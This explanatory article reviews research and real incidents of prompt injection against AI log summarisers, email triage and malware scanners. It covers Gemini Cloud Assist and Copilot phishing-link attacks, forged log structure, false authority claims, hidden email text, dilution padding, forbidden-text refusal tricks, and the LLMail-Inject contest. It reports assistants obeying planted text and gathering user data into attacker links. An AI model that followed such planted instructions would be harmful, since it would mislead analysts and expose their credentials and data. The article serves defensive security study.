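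Nakajima tried four models with four versions of the analyst's request, 50 times each. The strictest version set out the steps and required an answer in JSON, a structured data format, with separate entries for the verdict, the reasons and the suspicious tasks. Three models never followed the planted text under this version, and the fourth did so in 12% of trials. With less formal requests, the attack's success rate reached 100% for one model and between 34% and 96% for the other three.

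This supports the idea that free text is riskier, but the strict request also listed which signs of an attack the agent should look for, so some of the improvement may have come from the clearer instructions. That could also be why strict output worked better for Nakajima than fixed output did for Pandey and Bhujang. Nakajima's agent had to fill in its reasons and evidence as it answered, whereas Pandey and Bhujang's program only tidied up the answer afterwards.

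### Why searching for "benign" is a poor check

Pandey and Bhujang's results suggest that a security team would miss most misled summaries if it searched for the word "benign" and sent the matches to an analyst. Under forged structure with no defence, 96% of summaries failed, but none counted as giving an explicit benign label. Under false authority, 49% failed and 7% counted as giving that label. The other failed summaries described the attack mildly, said that no action was needed, or left the attack out, which gives a search no text to match.

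The exact share of failures that a simple word search would miss is uncertain. In the SQL injection example above, the model's summary ends with the word "benign", even though the study recorded no benign labels for that type of attack. Pandey and Bhujang seem to have counted formal verdicts rather than every use of the word. A word search would therefore catch some failures that a check for formal verdicts misses.

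Checking the summary against the alert would be more useful. If a SIEM rule fired because of sixty failed logins and one success, the summary should mention both. Software can check this without interpreting the planted text, but the check would not catch a summary that includes all the facts and then attributes them to an approved test.

An analyst may also miss a mistake even if the model adds a warning. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) discusses automation bias, the tendency to check an automated result less carefully than one's own work. In its experiments on AI tools for examining seized computers, an attack counted as successful unless the model's warning was specific enough to lead the examiner to the error. A vague warning such as "some details may need review" would not meet that standard.

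### What the study can't tell us

Pandey and Bhujang do not report how the model handled the same malicious logs without planted text. Language models also misjudge ordinary logs, so it is hard to say how many of the failures the planted text caused. If the model would have called 10% of the logs benign anyway, a 15% failure rate with planted text would be an increase of only five points.

The attacks that failed give a rough idea of the missing figure. The model made no errors on any task with fake encoding, and none on labels with direct overrides. It therefore seems to have recognised these attacks easily, and most of the 68% and 96% rates are probably due to the planted text. However, a clumsy instruction can itself make a log look suspicious, so the model might have done worse on the same logs without it.

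*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), a newer study, shows how large the errors can be without any planted text. It simulated a large technology company with 35 sources of logs and 26 types of attack. Detection software raised the alerts, and a language model decided which ones an analyst should see. In one test, the software detected 39 attacks. Google's Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed every alert for 17 of them (44%) and Gemini 4 did so for 12 (31%), which removed those attacks from the analysts' queue.

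These attacks were much harder to recognise than Pandey and Bhujang's. Canale's simulation included legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as engineers responding to an incident or a team launching a new service. The error rate without planted text can therefore be close to zero for textbook attacks and very high for ambiguous ones. To find out how vulnerable its assistant is, an organisation has to measure both rates on its own kind of alerts.

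Canale ran the same simulated events with and without planted text. Fixed instructions had almost no effect. Even when they appeared in every field the attacker could write, flash-lite closed only one extra attack because of them and left open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed no extra attacks and treated the ones containing planted text as more serious.

Canale then used a program that received the model's verdict on each attempt and rewrote the text. Among attacks that flash-lite had not already closed, this succeeded in 22% of cases on the first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 was harder to mislead. The first attempt worked in 17% of cases, and three more attempts produced no further successes. The successful texts were plausible cover stories, such as a claim that engineers had authorised software for an urgent repair. This fits Pandey and Bhujang's finding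 that false claims of authority work where direct orders fail.

Cover stories also get past defences that look for instructions, since a false statement contains no instruction. Breitinger and colleagues make this point about existing detection tools, but they also cite an experiment in which Thornton had eight models review code. Adding comments that falsely described the code as audited made no significant difference to the models' conclusions. A false claim may work better when the model can't check it. A code-review model can read the code, but a log assistant usually can't find out whether somebody approved a security test.

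The results are also limited because Pandey and Bhujang tested only gpt-4o-mini, which is far behind current models. They describe their results as a snapshot, and they provide good evidence that such results go out of date quickly. They built a simple simulator from earlier research on prompt injection, which predicted that direct overrides would succeed on 92% of undefended labels, but the real figure was zero. Their own figures for false authority could be just as wrong for a model released in 2026. LogJack, a separate set of tests, covers 2026 models in a setup where the log reader can also run commands.

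Real logs might make the attacks harder or easier. A logging system may cut off long fields or change special characters, which could break a forged ending. Real traffic also contains many odd but harmless entries, which might make a cover story easier to believe.

The study also processed each log separately, so the planted text was never mixed with other entries. The Emerging Evaluations Project tested larger batches on five small open models, using planted text meant to make the summary give the attacker's email address as the contact. With ten logs, one of them planted, the attack worked in 60.4% of runs. With 50 logs, one of them planted, it never worked, even though the search gave the model the planted entry every time. The work is self-published and used fairly weak models, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. Still, it is a good reason not to treat the 96% figure as the chance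 of corrupting a summary of a busy day's logs.

### Five alerts from one intrusion

An attacker usually does several things that could raise an alert. At the expenses portal, the team might get one alert for the failed logins, another for a sign-in from an unknown device, and three more as the attacker explores the finance employee's account. To stay hidden, the attacker has to get the model to dismiss all five.

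Suppose that every alert contains a false claim of authority and that the model's five decisions are independent, which means that the result for one alert doesn't affect the chances for the others. With no defence, the chance of suppressing each alert is 0.68, so the chance of suppressing all five is

0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 ≈ 0.15, or about 15%.

With fixed output, the attacker's chance of suppressing each alert is 0.33, and the chance of suppressing all five is 0.33⁵ ≈ 0.004, or about 0.4%. On these assumptions, a defence that roughly halves the success rate for one alert makes the attacker about 37 times less likely to suppress all five.

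The assumption of independence is doubtful when one model reads all five alerts. The model called 68% of a varied set of logs benign, which doesn't mean that it makes a fresh random choice for each alert. Pandey and Bhujang ran it at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from its answers. When Canale repeated a triage run at this setting, the model gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts, although Gemini 4 was not always consistent in other tests.

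Five alerts from the same intrusion may also share the same employee, the same kind of activity and the same planted sentence. If the model accepts the claim about an approved test once, it will probably accept it again. In the extreme case, it accepts all five claims or none of them. The attacker's chance of suppressing all five alerts is then 68% with no defence and 33% with fixed output, and five alerts protect the defender no better than one.

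Reading the alerts together could make the attack more or less likely to succeed. The model might classify the first alert as part of an approved test and use that to explain the other four. It might also be less likely to accept the claim when it keeps appearing. In the Emerging Evaluations Project's tests with ten logs, planting the text in several entries reduced the success rate from 60.4% to 13.6%. The attacker at the expenses portal, whose sentence appears in every login attempt, might have had a better chance of success by using it only once.

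Alerts that the attacker can't write to give the defender more protection. An alert about a sign-in from an unknown device may contain only details recorded by the company's own systems, so the attacker can't add a false explanation. Canale tested this in a more complete system, where fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts and the model judged the rest. The attacking program targeted seven intrusions and twice got Gemini 4 to close an alert. Both times, the analysts still received another alert from the same intrusion, in which the attacker couldn't plant any text.

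## Gemini Cloud Assist: a log summary that delivered a phishing link

Liv Matan, a researcher at the security company Tenable, showed that planted log text could also mislead a commercial product. He got Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for people who run systems on Google Cloud, to put a phishing link in its summary of a log entry. Unlike the planted text in the laboratory tests, which hid an attack from the analyst, this text used the summary to attack the analyst. Matan used the real product with a mock victim, and Tenable did not report any criminal use of the flaw.

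### What the assistant does with logs

Cloud Assist answers questions about an organisation's cloud resources, such as its servers, databases and access settings, and helps users find out why something has stopped working. Many of its users are engineers rather than SOC analysts, but both groups read the same logs. Google Cloud has also added a "security worker" that explains security findings to non-specialists.

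In Logs Explorer, the page for searching logs, a user can select an entry and press "Explain this log entry". According to Google Cloud's *Summarize log entries with Gemini assistance*, this sends the model only the text of that entry and a request to summarise it. A user can also ask a question in a chat panel, and the assistant then looks up the records it needs. It does this with delegated access, according to Google Cloud's *IAM requirements for using Gemini Cloud Assist*.

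### From a web request to a phishing link

Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes the attack and flaws in two other Gemini products. The mock victim had a Cloud Function, a small program that runs on Google's servers when a web request arrives. Matan sent it a request with planted text in the User-Agent field, which normally names the browser. He didn't need an account with the victim, and Google's logging service stored the text as it would any other User-Agent value.

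He then acted as the victim, found the entry in Logs Explorer and asked Cloud Assist about it. The summary contained his message and a clickable link. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* describes the link's destination as a Google phishing page, and Tenable's video of the attack ends with the attacker obtaining the victim's login details.

Tenable found that an ordinary question could also lead the assistant to the poisoned entry, even if the victim had not selected it. The question could be about the latest run of a Cloud Function, for example, or about why an app was failing for some users.

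Attackers can also plant text in the logs of many other Google Cloud services, including virtual machines, load balancers and storage. They have to be able to reach the service over the internet but don't necessarily need permission to use it. Tenable pointed out that attackers could therefore send the same text to large numbers of organisations and wait for someone to ask Gemini about their logs.

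### How the text left its field and stayed out of sight

This kind of log entry is a structured record in which each field has a name and a value, and punctuation shows where each value and each group of fields ends. Matan began his text with the punctuation that would normally close the User-Agent field and the group around it. He put his instructions after that, so they appeared to be outside the log data.

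The false ending only had to look real to the model. Pandey and Bhujang later tested the same idea in the laboratory under the name "forged structure". Tenable did not publish a success rate or say whether the instructions would have worked without the false ending.

The analyst was unlikely to see the planted text. Cloud Assist showed a shortened version of the prompt it had sent to the model, and the full log text appeared only if the user opened a section called "Additional prompt details". An analyst who left it closed saw a normal request for an explanation and an answer with a link in it. The planted text was also in the original log entry, but people press the button to avoid working through the entry themselves.

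### What the assistant's read access could add

Matan demonstrated a phishing link that could expose the analyst's password. Tenable also described, but did not demonstrate, a theft of cloud data. In this scenario, the planted text is an instruction for the assistant to list all of the organisation's publicly exposed resources, or the mistakes in its permission settings, and put the results in a link. Tenable wrote that this "should be possible" because Cloud Assist can query Google's Cloud Asset API, which holds an inventory of an organisation's resources.

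The two attacks differ in whether they use the assistant's read access. Without that access, the link can contain only what the attacker wrote or what was already in the log entry. An assistant with read access could also run the attacker's query using the analyst's permissions and add the answer to the link's address. If the analyst clicked the link, the answer would reach the attacker's server. Google recommends giving Cloud Assist users the Cloud Asset Viewer role, which covers resources, policies and configurations, so many analysts probably have the permissions this attack would need.

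An attacker can find exposed servers by scanning the internet, but usually can't see mistakes in permission settings from outside. With a list of those mistakes, the attacker would know which accounts are worth stealing.

The scenario is less convincing for the "Explain this log entry" button. According to Google's current documentation, those summaries use only the text of the entry, so the model would have no inventory data to put in the link. That documentation may not describe the version Matan tested in 2024. The chat panel is the more likely route, because the assistant already looks up records there to answer questions.

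Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, the advisory that credits Matan, rates the risk as medium and lists unauthorised actions among the possible outcomes, but Tenable didn't demonstrate those either. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot issues with Gemini Cloud Assist investigations* rules out such actions for the feature that investigates faults, because the software never uses its access token to change data. An attacker could still make that feature read data.

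The attack Matan did demonstrate could be the more damaging of the two. If the analyst enters her password on the phishing page and no second login check stops the attacker, he can sign in as her, search the inventory himself and do anything else her account allows.

### What Google's fix closed and what it left

Tenable reported the flaw on 19 December 2024. Google confirmed it two weeks later, paid a bounty in February and told Tenable on 5 March 2025 that it had fixed the problem. Cloud Assist now displays any link the model writes in a log summary as plain text, showing both the wording and the full web address.

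This closes one outbound channel, since clicking a link can no longer send data to the attacker. It also stops harmless link text from hiding a suspicious address. An analyst would have to copy the address into her browser, which gives her a chance to read it first.

The fix doesn't keep the planted text away from the model or stop the model from repeating it. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a demonstration in which a researcher hid instructions in an email. Gemini's summary of the email in Google Workspace ended with a false warning that the reader's password had been compromised, along with a phone number to call. The same approach, which doesn't need a link, could work in a log summary.

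A related flaw in Google's general Gemini assistant let attackers extract a user's saved information. Google had already restricted images and links in the assistant's answers, but Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* reports that it could still open web pages. The researchers got it to request a page on their server with a mock victim's saved information in the address. The data reached the server without the victim clicking on anything. Google has since blocked this route.

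Cloud Assist has gained new features since the fix, including investigations that start automatically when an alert fires and run under an agent identity, according to Google Cloud's overview. Planted text could therefore reach the model before anyone asks a question. The assistant also works with Slack, WhatsApp and ServiceNow. Many messaging programs automatically turn a plain web address into a link, which could undo the fix for summaries that people read there. The overview doesn't mention how Google handles this, so an organisation using these integrations should test whether web addresses in summaries become links.

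Liv Matan also tried Azure Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for its own cloud. The abstract of Matan's talk *Read Between The Logs* (2025) says that Azure Copilot did not yet seem "mature enough to be susceptible". That judgement applies to an early version, and the product may become vulnerable if it gains the ability to read more logs.

### False security notices in Microsoft Copilot

*CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published by the security company Permiso in March 2026, describes a similar weakness in the email summaries of Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot. Testing the real product, Permiso's researchers added text to the end of an email telling Copilot to include a message of their choosing in its summary. An attacker could use formatting to hide this text from the recipient while leaving it readable to the model.

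When the email contained little apart from an obvious instruction, Copilot detected it and refused to write a summary. Longer and more natural emails gave mixed results, which depended on where the user asked for the summary:

- **Outlook's "Summarize" button** sometimes refused and sometimes wrote a normal summary. In other cases, pieces of the planted text appeared in the answer.
- **The Copilot pane in Outlook** was usually more cautious, but followed the hidden instructions in some email programs.
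- **Copilot in Teams** was the most likely to write a normal summary and then add the attacker's message.

Permiso used this to produce a false security notice. Copilot summarised the email accurately, then displayed a warning below the summary about a sign-in from an unknown device, with a link for securing the account. Permiso didn't publish the number of attempts, so we can't tell from the results how much riskier Teams was. The results do show that a company can't test one version of an assistant and assume the others behave the same way. Employees are unlikely to know the difference, and someone whose request fails in Outlook may try again in Teams.

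In some of Permiso's tests, Copilot also searched the user's recent Teams messages and put information from them in the attacker's link. Tenable had only proposed this step for Cloud Assist. Permiso's attack required the user to click the link, unlike the earlier EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Permiso did not report that the data reached an outside server.

Microsoft reproduced the behaviour within a week of Permiso's report in January and finished releasing its fixes on 11 March. It traced part of the problem to how certain apps displayed and handled links. This suggests a repair similar to Google's, although Permiso does not describe the changes in detail. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.1 out of 10 and lists the Android and iOS versions of Copilot and Microsoft's Edge browser among the affected products. A March assessment in GCVE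 (2026), a public catalogue of software flaws, records no known exploitation.

### Do people trust the summary more than the email?

Andi Ahmeti of Permiso, who found the Copilot flaw, told Underhill (2026), in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*, that people have learned to distrust suspicious emails but that this scepticism "does not transfer to AI-generated summaries". He considered this more interesting than Copilot's following the instructions.

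There are good reasons to think he is right. An email shows its sender, and the mail system may add a warning that it came from outside the company. A summary can omit both and show the phishing message in the software vendor's own interface. The reader also asked for the summary, unlike a phishing email. In Cloud Assist, the analyst is already on a Google page, so a request to sign in to Google again might not seem strange.

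However, Permiso tested only Copilot's behaviour. It reported no experiment comparing the responses of people who saw the false notice in an email with those of people who saw it in a summary. A security analyst might also be harder to fool than Ahmeti suggests, since there is no obvious reason for an explanation of a log entry to include a password request.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest large experiment. The researchers secretly compromised AI agents and recruited 303 people online to use them for ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. Of the participants who saw only a general notice at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. An alert that interrupted the work raised these figures to 25.0% and 17.2%. It helped less in the email task, where the share who noticed rose from 9.3% to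 15%, perhaps because an email is harder to check.

Technical expertise didn't seem to help. With only the general notice, 6.8% of the technical professionals spotted a problem, compared with 9.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Few if any of them were doing the work of a SOC analyst.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Li and colleagues also count 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack, so the lower figures may be rates per task rather than per person. The paper also gives two different sets of group sizes for the three kinds of warning, which makes the benefit of the interrupting alert harder to judge. Still, most participants missed the attacks on any reading of the figures.

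The experiment lacks a comparison with the same lure in an email. People miss ordinary phishing too, so a low detection rate with an AI agent doesn't prove that the agent made the lure more convincing. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) has a similar gap. It gave 15 untrained people security advice from a good chatbot and a malicious one, but did not compare chatbots with another source of the same advice.

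Research on automation bias makes Permiso's claim more plausible but doesn't settle it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence that people follow incorrect advice from automated systems, including in medical diagnosis, but adds that the size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. SOC analysts are accountable for their decisions, and *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites research in which they used language models for help but made those decisions themselves. That habit may do less to protect their passwords than their judgments about alerts, because an analyst who carefully checks whether an alert is real may still click on a link without thinking of it as a decision.

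Thurner and colleagues suggest comparing how junior and senior analysts handle alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model. Researchers could adapt this experiment to answer the question by adding a false sign-in notice, showing it to half of the analysts in the original log or email and to the other half in a summary, and counting how many in each group follow the link.

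## Phishing emails and malware written to mislead AI security tools

Criminals have already put text meant for AI security tools into phishing emails and malware. Most of these cases are real attacks, unlike the laboratory tests and product demonstrations described so far, but there is little evidence that the text worked. Several reports come from companies whose own products caught the attack. None of them identifies an organisation that missed an attack because planted text misled its AI.

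### Why reporting an email sends it to the assistant

Many companies give employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, which can send them straight to an assistant such as Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent. The queue of reported emails therefore collects hostile text by design. Filar and Luthra of Sublime Security, a company that sells AI email protection, point out that a security product must assume its input is unsafe, while most AI products can assume it is safe.

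The queue can also give an attacker a second chance. If a mail filter lets a phishing email through and an employee reports it, the triage model reads the same planted text that the filter read. If the text misleads that model too, the email stays in the inboxes of colleagues who also received it.

The assistant may read text that the employee never saw. Most emails contain a plain-text version and an HTML version, which adds colours, fonts and layout. Mail programs normally display the HTML version. A sender can hide text in it by setting the font size to zero, matching the text's colour to the background, or putting the text below a long blank space. Most people also won't see text that appears only in the plain-text version, even though its formatting is normal.

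Software that sends the whole message to a model also sends any hidden text. In a test email described by Gibney in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Outlook displayed 537 characters and the model received 1,009. Images can also hide text. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) reports that consultants testing clients' AI applications got a model to follow instructions in a 1×1-pixel image.

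### A phishing email that asked for long reasoning

In August 2025 a phishing email warned recipients that their Gmail password was about to expire and urged them to confirm it. The email also contained hidden text in the style of a prompt, according to Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection*, which follows an analysis by a researcher named Anurag. The text instructed an AI model to reason at great length and produce irrelevant perspectives. Bhardwaj notes in *promptbait* (2025) that the sender put this text in the plain-text version of the email.

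A request like this could work without changing how the model would classify the email. Security tools usually limit how long a model can spend on each message, so a model that spends that time on irrelevant questions may never check the malicious link. The result then depends on what the tool does when it has no verdict. If it sends the email to an analyst, the attacker has only wasted some computing time. If it delivers the email or closes the alert, the attack has succeeded.

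Nobody has shown that the text affected any security tool. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection in Email Phishing* (Apostol, 2025) describes the technique only as "possible" prompt injection. The email reached inboxes, but Cyber Security News attributes this to the attacker's use of SendGrid, a legitimate bulk-mail service. The link also went through a Microsoft address and a captcha, which blocks automated scanners. These older techniques could explain any success the campaign had.

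### Hiding a phishing email among innocent words

In May 2026 Bertiger and Wescott, who also work at Sublime, described a less obvious technique that they see much more often, in which attackers hide harmless text in phishing emails. One email posed as a cloud storage renewal notice, and its HTML contained the terms and conditions from a genuine Adidas newsletter in size-zero font. Another posed as a health-insurance announcement and included a passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. The attackers apparently hoped the hidden text would make the emails look enough like ordinary newsletters for an AI filter to let them through.

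Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, although the hidden text contains no instructions. The model still assesses whether the email is phishing, but the hidden text makes the signs of an attack harder to detect by surrounding them with a large amount of harmless material.

A simple filter that adds up evidence shows how this can work. Suppose that urgent wording, an unknown sender and a suspicious link lead the filter to estimate odds of 50 to 1 that an email is phishing. The attacker adds 20 phrases that are slightly more common in honest emails, and the filter multiplies the odds by 0.8 for each one. The new odds are

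50 × 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.58 to 1.

The estimated chance of phishing falls from 98% to about 37%, although the link is as dangerous as before. A language model can also mistake padding for evidence that an email is legitimate, even though it doesn't calculate its verdict this way. Padding should count for very little, because an attacker can copy as much of it as they like.

Defences against planted instructions don't stop dilution. A model that never obeyed instructions in an email could still misjudge a diluted one. A detector that looks for instructions would also miss diluted emails, as it would miss the cover stories in Canale's tests. An analyst could check the claims in those stories, but the Adidas newsletter makes no claim about the phishing link. Dilution can only produce a wrong verdict, though, so an attacker who wants the assistant to send out data or disable an account has to get it to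 do something specific.

Hidden text is itself a useful warning sign. Steve Wilson, co-chair of the OWASP GenAI Security Project, which ranks the main risks in language-model applications, told ReversingLabs that detecting deliberately hidden text is much easier than recognising every malicious prompt. Ordinary software can compare what a person would see with what the model would receive. The amount of hidden text matters, because some legitimate newsletters hide a line or two of preview text.

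Sublime's product flagged both emails as malicious. Its AI agent also identified the story in the second one as irrelevant and probably there to evade filters. Wescott told IT Brew "We did not see it work", though he could imagine the padding changing the verdict if, for example, the rest of the email contained only weak signs of phishing.

### A phishing email in the AI's own voice

A month later, Sublime reported a case closer to the usual idea of prompt injection. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a campaign that used compromised business accounts to send fake links to shared documents. The links led through a Google address to a page that stole passwords. The emails had a long blank space under the link, followed by small grey text and an unrelated email conversation.

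The grey text imitated information from the Edge browser about the user's open tabs. It then switched to the first person, as though an AI assistant were describing how it used this information, and ended with a statement that the assistant ignored any embedded instructions.

Scholten and Filar think the attacker wanted the model to mistake these sentences for its own reasoning. The model might then focus on the imaginary browser tab and overlook the phishing link. The closing statement sounds like a safety rule, which could make the whole passage look like part of the tool's standing instructions. A check for invisible text might also miss the passage, since a recipient who scrolled far enough could read it.

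The text could also have got there by accident. It opens with a fragment that looks like a request about HTML formatting, and the rest resembles the background information a browser gives its built-in assistant. The attacker may have used such an assistant to write the email and copied too much of its output. Scholten and Filar treat the text as a deliberate attack on AI scanners, but they also suggest the fake browser data might have served as a tracking code or a marker for the phishing page.

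Sublime's agent flagged these emails too, so the text failed against at least one product. A company is more likely to blog about attacks its product caught than ones it missed, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often such emails get through. Filar and Luthra say that Sublime reviews missed attacks for attempts to manipulate its AI and turns any confirmed bypass into a test. They give no figures for bypasses but acknowledge that no model is completely safe from prompt injection.

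### Malware with a message for the analyst's model

Security teams also use language models to examine suspicious programs. The model reads the code and explains what it does, and some set-ups also let the model give the final verdict or run commands. An attacker can therefore put ordinary sentences in the malware's code for the model to read.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early example of malware written to mislead AI tools. In June 2025 someone in the Netherlands uploaded a program called Skynet to VirusTotal, a site that scans files for malware. The program contained an order to forget earlier instructions, act as a calculator and report that there was no malware. Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued the analysis without following the order.

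The Skynet malware is weak evidence of a real attack. It was unfinished, and it printed the data it collected to the screen instead of sending it to anyone. Check Point Research thought it might be a component or an experiment and did not connect it to any victim.

Briefly's *Malicious npm Package Uses Hidden Prompt and Script to Evade AI Security* reports that a malicious package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, contained a sentence telling AI scanners that the code was legitimate. Developers downloaded the package thousands of times, but this doesn't show that the sentence fooled a scanner, because the package imitated the name of a genuine tool and developers often install packages without scanning them.

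### Text that makes the model refuse

In June 2026 the attackers behind Hades, a wave of malicious Python packages, tried to stop the analysis altogether. Hades was part of a larger campaign known as Shai-Hulud, which steals developers' passwords and access keys. Plushcap, summarising work by the security company Socket, counted 37 malicious files across 19 packages. Some of the packages were altered versions of genuine bioinformatics tools, and SC Media reports that others had names resembling popular packages.

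The main malicious file was over five megabytes long. According to Endor Labs, its first 99 lines were a comment posing as a classified briefing. Computers ignore comments when they run a program. The Indian Express describes the text as a request for help with nuclear or biological weapons. AI companies train their models to refuse such requests, so a model that read the comment might refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code. If a scanner gave the model only the beginning of the file, the model might see little besides the comment.

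*Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Socket, which considered this a practical trick against "naive LLM-first triage systems". Socket added that ordinary detection methods still worked, such as searching the code for known patterns or watching what the program does. As with the Gmail email, a refusal helps the attacker only if the tool treats it as a clean result. A well-designed scanner would treat the refusal as suspicious, since legitimate software has little reason to contain a request about bombs.

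Socket's AI detection system found the packages despite the trick. Zscaler, another security company, nevertheless lists "AI-based scanner analysis" in a table as the layer of trust that Hades bypassed, without identifying a scanner that missed the malware. Security Boulevard's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026), a copy of Zscaler's article, introduces the technique more cautiously as one "designed to evade" AI scanners.

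A test by the security company Tracebit gives better evidence that forbidden text can stop a model in general. Tracebit placed such text beside passwords and keys in a simulated Amazon cloud account, to protect them from AI agents that break into systems. It ran 152 attacks with five models. The Indian Express reports that the share of attacks in which an agent gained full administrator access fell from 57% to 5% when the text was in a decoy password. For Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable agent in the test, the share fell from 93% to zero.

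These were laboratory tests of agents carrying out attacks, and a model asked to examine malware might respond differently. The result for Opus 4.8 is still worrying for defenders. More capable models have generally been better at ignoring planted instructions, but the most capable model tested here stopped every time. If this trick depends on a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, improving that training could make the trick more effective.

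### Injection during real break-ins

A September 2026 report from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, connects prompt injection to real break-ins, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. In March, Mandiant responded to incidents linked to TeamPCP, a group that had tampered with software that other organisations use. The group stole AI data and login details for AI services, and its techniques included prompt injection against AI coding assistants and security scanners.

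This is stronger evidence of real use than a file uploaded to VirusTotal, because Mandiant was helping organisations that attackers had already broken into. However, Help Net Security does not describe the injected text or say whether it fooled a scanner. TeamPCP had other ways to get in, so its thefts don't show that the injection helped.

### Has this become routine?

Some accounts suggest that such attacks are now an established threat. Gibney, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, writes that indirect prompt injection has become "field-deployed", and The Indian Express reports that more attackers are using it to shut down AI defences. Wilson was more cautious, telling ReversingLabs that attackers are experimenting and that people sell tools for this in underground communities, but that he had seen no evidence of a "routine, large-scale email attack technique".

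Part of the disagreement is about what counts as prompt injection. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen distinct cases of diluted phishing emails in a single week. That suggests regular use, but we can't tell how common dilution is without the total number of phishing emails. Attacks that give the model instructions are much rarer. Bertiger and Wescott put them at less than 1%, presumably of the injection attempts that Sublime sees. Wilson's caution therefore fits Sublime's evidence on these attacks, but dilution may already be fairly common.

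Public records of incidents don't settle the question either. OWASP's August 2026 list ranks prompt injection as the greatest risk in language-model applications because practitioners consider it so serious, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks become public. Attackers may also seldom try it, because ordinary phishing still works. Attacks that trick the assistant into a wrong verdict are also hard to count, because the victim sees only an email that the assistant labelled harmless.

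### LLMail-Inject: a contest with unlimited retries

A contest can measure success rates that reports of real attacks can't, because the organisers see every failed attempt. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by Microsoft and other organisations, in which 839 participants attacked a simulated email assistant between December 2024 and April 2025. The emails were invented, and there were no real victims.

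Each participant wrote an email to an imaginary user. The user then asked the assistant to summarise recent emails or answer a question about a project or budget. A participant won if the email avoided detection and got the assistant to send a message the user had not requested, with the right content and to the right address. At the hardest of the four levels, the assistant first had to find a profit forecast in another email and include it in the message.

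Participants knew which defence they faced. They couldn't see the assistant's answer, but after every attempt the contest website showed them which steps had succeeded, such as avoiding detection or getting the assistant to use its email tool. They could try as often as they liked.

The organisers used two models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The table shows how teams did at the hardest level during the first phase. The success rates are for GPT-4o-mini, and the averages include only teams that eventually succeeded.

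| Defence | How it works | Teams that succeeded | Average attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | A classifier looks for text that resembles a prompt injection | 60% | 55 |
| Spotlighting | Random markers identify the emails as data, and the model's instructions forbid it to obey them | 53% | Not reported |
| TaskTracker | Software checks whether the model's internal activity suggests that its task has changed | 44% | 165 |
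| LLM judge | A language model decides whether the email is an attack | 32% | 535 |
| All four together | The email has to get past every defence | 17% | Not reported |

The number of attempts varied enormously between teams, so the averages are only rough. They still show that a defence can fail after blocking hundreds of emails from one team.

Counting individual emails makes the defences look much stronger. Participants made 370,724 submissions in the first phase, and 3,018 of them (0.8%) succeeded. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that the emails most likely to control the assistant were also easier to detect. About 19% of the detected emails got the assistant to call its email tool, compared with about 4% of the undetected ones. An attacker therefore has to write an email that influences the model without triggering the detector.

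A sender who can retry doesn't need a high success rate. If every attempt had an independent 0.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55, or 55%.

If each attempt had an independent 0.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts would be about 98%. Real attempts aren't independent, and the 0.8% figure combines easy and difficult targets. A team that learned from its failures could succeed sooner, while another might never beat the defence it faces.

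Criminals don't get the feedback that contestants got after each email. They may see that a recipient clicked a link, but not why an email failed. They could get better feedback by buying the same security product and testing emails on their own account. They can also send the same email to thousands of organisations. Each organisation then sees only one attempt, and the attacker needs only a few of their defences to fail.

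The successful emails took different forms, which also helps explain why detectors struggle. Some teams imitated the markers that show a model where a new user message begins. Others wrote normal-looking requests from a colleague, or plain statements with no direct order. One team succeeded against Phi-3 by submitting the contest's own description of the task. GPT-4o-mini was harder to mislead with direct instructions, and successful attacks on it usually used text that seemed relevant to the user's request.

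The organisers then ran a second phase with better detectors and a list of known attacks to block. The success rate fell to 0.3% of 90,916 submissions, and no email beat the combined defences when the assistant used OpenAI's model. This phase was shorter and included only the two easier levels, so it doesn't prove that the combination is unbeatable. Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran four detectors on 25,323 first-phase emails that had triggered the email tool. At least one detector caught 99.8% of them, but all four missed the remaining 50 or so.

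These figures don't apply directly to phishing triage. Getting a "harmless" verdict should be easier than the contest's task, because the attacker doesn't have to make the model use a tool with exactly the right address and content. However, a triage model is already checking for signs of an attack, whereas the contest's assistant was trying to help its user. Both contest models are also old. Canale's tests used newer models, and retrying helped against the smaller Gemini model but not against Gemini 4.

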